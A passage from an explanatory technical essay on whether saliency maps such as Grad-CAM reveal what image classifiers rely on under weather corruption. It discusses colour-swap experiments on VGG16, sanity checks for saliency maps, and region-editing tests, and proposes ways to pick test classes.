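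Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) compared maps this way in *AR2*, using class activation mapping, the simpler method that Grad-CAM generalises. They took the top few predicted classes for either the clean or the corrupted picture and measured the mean squared difference between the two pictures' maps for each class. In ordinary networks, corruption shifted the highlighted areas or broke them up, and they report that this went along with lower accuracy.

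They then trained a ResNet-34 to keep its maps for corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures close to its maps for the clean versions. Its corruption error in snow fell from 68.6% to 29.1%, while training on the same kind of snowy pictures without matching the maps lowered it only to 62.7%. Keeping the maps steady seems to help, but the training also changes the filters that produce the maps, so the gain could come from better use of any cue.

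A stable map isn't necessarily accurate either. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) tested eight methods of turning computer programs into images. The methods whose maps changed least under noise produced maps that were poor at highlighting the most predictive regions, and the method with the most faithful maps ranked seventh for stability. A fox map that looks the same in snow is therefore weak evidence that the model still uses the same features.

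### White gravel

In *Style-Based Neural Architectures for Real-Time Weather Classification*, Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026) trained networks to label photographs as sun, rain, snow or fog. Their best network keeps only the first nine layers of a ResNet-50, because deeper layers tend to ignore changes in appearance such as brightness and colour. Its score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 98.8% on their own test pictures and between 79% and 94% on four other collections.

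This network labelled a scene with white gravel on the ground as snow. Grad-CAM highlighted the gravel, which helps rule out other possible causes of the mistake, such as the sky or a pale building. But the gravel is white like snow and perhaps has a similar fine, even grain, and the map doesn't show which of these the network responded to. Ouattara and colleagues also mention a white wall that a model took for snow. A wall usually has less grain than gravel, which hints that whiteness matters more.

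Two edits to the gravel would test this directly:

| Edit | Answer if whiteness decides | Answer if grain decides |
|---|---|---|
| Darken the gravel, keep the grain | Not snow | Snow |
| Smooth away the grain, keep it white | Snow | Not snow |

If either edit is enough to remove the "snow" answer, the network needs both cues.

Another approach is to use a concept bottleneck model, which first scores concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from those scores. The scores therefore show what each prediction is based on. In one set of results on bird photographs in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026), the mildest fog changed the top-scoring concept in 57% of pictures, while accuracy was 60%. So in at least 17% of pictures, the model gave the right answer even though the fog had changed its top-scoring concept.

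### Explanations that keep colour

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed a method called FGVis that can show colour as well as place. It looks for the smallest part of a picture that is enough to keep the network's answer. A mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel in each colour channel, so it can keep a pixel's red value and remove its blue one. If x is the picture and r a plain grey image, the explanation is

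$$e = m\,x + (1-m)\,r$$

The method adjusts m to minimise

$$\varphi(y_x, y_e) + \lambda \sum m$$

Here φ is small when the model gives the same answer for the explanation e as for the picture x, and λ sets the penalty for keeping more of the picture.

Without a safeguard, this search can produce evidence for a class that isn't in the picture. When Wagner and colleagues tested it on 1,000 pictures, it produced a convincing explanation for an absent class every time. They then allowed a neuron to respond to the explanation only if it had responded to the original picture in the same place, and no more strongly. This cut the false explanations to two in 1,000 for VGG16 and to none for three other networks.

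For VGG16, the explanations of school buses were mostly yellow, while those of minivans were mainly edges and often lost the car's colour. Wagner and colleagues sensibly treat this only as a first sign that colour matters for school buses, since almost any part of a school bus that the mask keeps will be yellow.

### Swapping colours, class by class

They followed up by changing the pictures. Starting with the ImageNet validation pictures that VGG16 had classified correctly, they rearranged the colour channels in two ways and counted how many pictures kept the right label. The percentages are therefore shares of the pictures that were right before the swap, not ordinary accuracies:

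| Class | Pictures right before the swap | Still right, first swap | Still right, second swap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redbone (a reddish dog) | 31 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Orange | 35 | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| School bus | 42 | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| Minivan | 21 | 71% | 95% | 83% |
| Tractor | 37 | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| African chameleon | 40 | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Weimaraner (a grey dog) | 44 | 93% | 100% | 97% |
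| Zebra | 47 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two swaps turn every hue by a third of the colour wheel, in opposite directions, so an orange fox would become violet or green. Each swap is a fixed version of channel shuffling, so besides removing the right colour, it can alter contrast and mislead the network.

A class can score high either because the network doesn't depend on its colour or because the swap barely changes its images. Tractors come in many colours, so the network may have learned to recognise them by other cues. Zebras and Weimaraners are nearly grey, and the swap doesn't change a grey pixel because its three channels are equal. Their high scores are therefore weak evidence that the network ignores colour. Tinting a Weimaraner's coat brown would be a fairer test.

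A low score depends on which other labels the model can choose from. ImageNet has many dog breeds, and two other reddish-brown dogs, the vizsla and the Rhodesian ridgeback, also kept 3% or less. These breeds have broadly similar outlines, so colour may be what separates them from other dogs.

An average over classes hides these differences. Redbone, school bus, minivan and tractor average 47%, which is far from the result for any of the four. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 80 lost at least 75% of their correct answers. If the other 920 had lost none, classes would still have kept 92% to 94% of their correct answers on average. Greyscale tests show modest average losses, but a few classes could likewise depend heavily on colour.

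### Choosing classes for a weather test

The differences between classes can help test whether weather lowers accuracy by changing colours. School buses and oranges could form a colour-dependent group, with minivans and tractors for comparison. If paler colours cause much of the loss in fog, the first group should lose more accuracy than the second. Zebras would be a poor choice for the second group, because their result doesn't show that the model can do without colour.

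School buses might also be harder to recognise in fog for other reasons, so the groups should have similar clean accuracy and lose about as much accuracy as each other under a mild blur. It's best to avoid classes that snow suggests, such as snowplows. If the groups do equally well in fog, the faint yellow that remains may be enough for the model to recognise the school buses, or it may be using other cues instead. Turning the foggy pictures grey would help show which explanation is right.

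The tester should repeat the swap on the model under test, because VGG16 is an old network and a newer one may depend on colour for different classes. More pictures would also help, because the samples were small. VGG16 classified only 21 minivan pictures correctly before the swap, and it still got 15 of them right after one swap and 20 after the other. For the redbone, a result of 0 out of 31 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

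### When maps mislead

Some maps look convincing but have little to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal. Grad-CAM's maps and plain gradient maps did, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients, stayed almost the same. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed for showing details such as the tiger cat's stripes, also barely changed.

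In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. This makes the method especially risky for testing whether a network relies on shape, because a map full of outlines seems to confirm that it does.

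In *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023) tested networks on a task that couldn't be solved from outlines. Every picture contained a grey circle among small squares, and the circle's brightness determined the class. Guided Backpropagation tends to highlight edges whether or not they matter, so the researchers modified it to measure the effect of whole patches. On many pictures, the new map correctly marked the circle's interior. Scrambling all the pixels in both training and testing lowered their larger network's accuracy only from 98.2% to 97.6%, so brightness was nearly sufficient without shape.

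Researchers still use the random-weights check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a vision transformer. A map can change when the weights are randomised and still highlight the wrong regions, so the paper goes too far in treating a pass as a sign that the model responds to the highlighted regions.

Grad-CAM can highlight parts of a picture that the model can't use. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) demonstrates this with a version of VGG16 built to ignore the bottom 24% of a picture. The test pictures had one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden part. On the paper's scale, Grad-CAM put about 22% of the map's strength in the hidden part. A uniformly bright map would score 49%, so Grad-CAM's maps were concentrated in the visible part, but they shouldn't have highlighted the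 hidden part at all, since the model couldn't use it.

The error comes from giving each channel a single weight. If a channel matters at the top of the picture, Grad-CAM also highlights its signals at the bottom, even when later layers don't use them. HiResCAM, a variant that weights each position separately, scored zero, but it left 61% of the picture blank, including large areas that the network could use.

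Maps are also poor at revealing a cue that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The maps could confirm reliance on the tag or stripes when the tester knew what to look for, but they did worse with the blur. They also wrongly indicated reliance on these cues in networks that ignored them. In a study with 200 people, none of the explanations helped participants who hadn't been told what might be wrong. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some methods may detect unknown cues.

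The result for blur from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues is a reason for caution in weather research, because haze also spreads over a picture and has no outline to highlight. However, they did not test Grad-CAM or FGVis.

### Editing the highlighted region

A heat map can suggest which region of a picture matters to a model, but we have to change that region to find out whether it does. *AtomEx* (2026) does this by replacing the highlighted region with pixels from another picture and counting how often a vision transformer's answer changes. It then subtracts the rate for a region of the same shape elsewhere in the picture. For regions highlighted by the paper's own method, the difference was about 70 percentage points for both beagles and school buses. A disc in the centre of the picture gave 24 points for beagles but only 6 for school buses, so the school-bus result can't be explained mainly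 by the maps highlighting the centre.

Replacing a region removes its shape, texture and colour together, so this test can show that the bus matters but not whether its yellow paint does. To test the paint, we could recolour the highlighted part of the bus while keeping its grey values, and make the same change to an equally large region elsewhere for comparison. Doing this in both clear and snowy pictures would show whether the model still uses the colour that remains visible through the snow. To test whether it relies on outlines, we could, for example, bend the contours without changing the paint.

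*AtomEx* includes one test of colour, on ultrasound videos of newborns' hearts in which colour shows blood flow. Removing the colour changed the models' decisions more than a control edit did, which is direct evidence that those models use colour.
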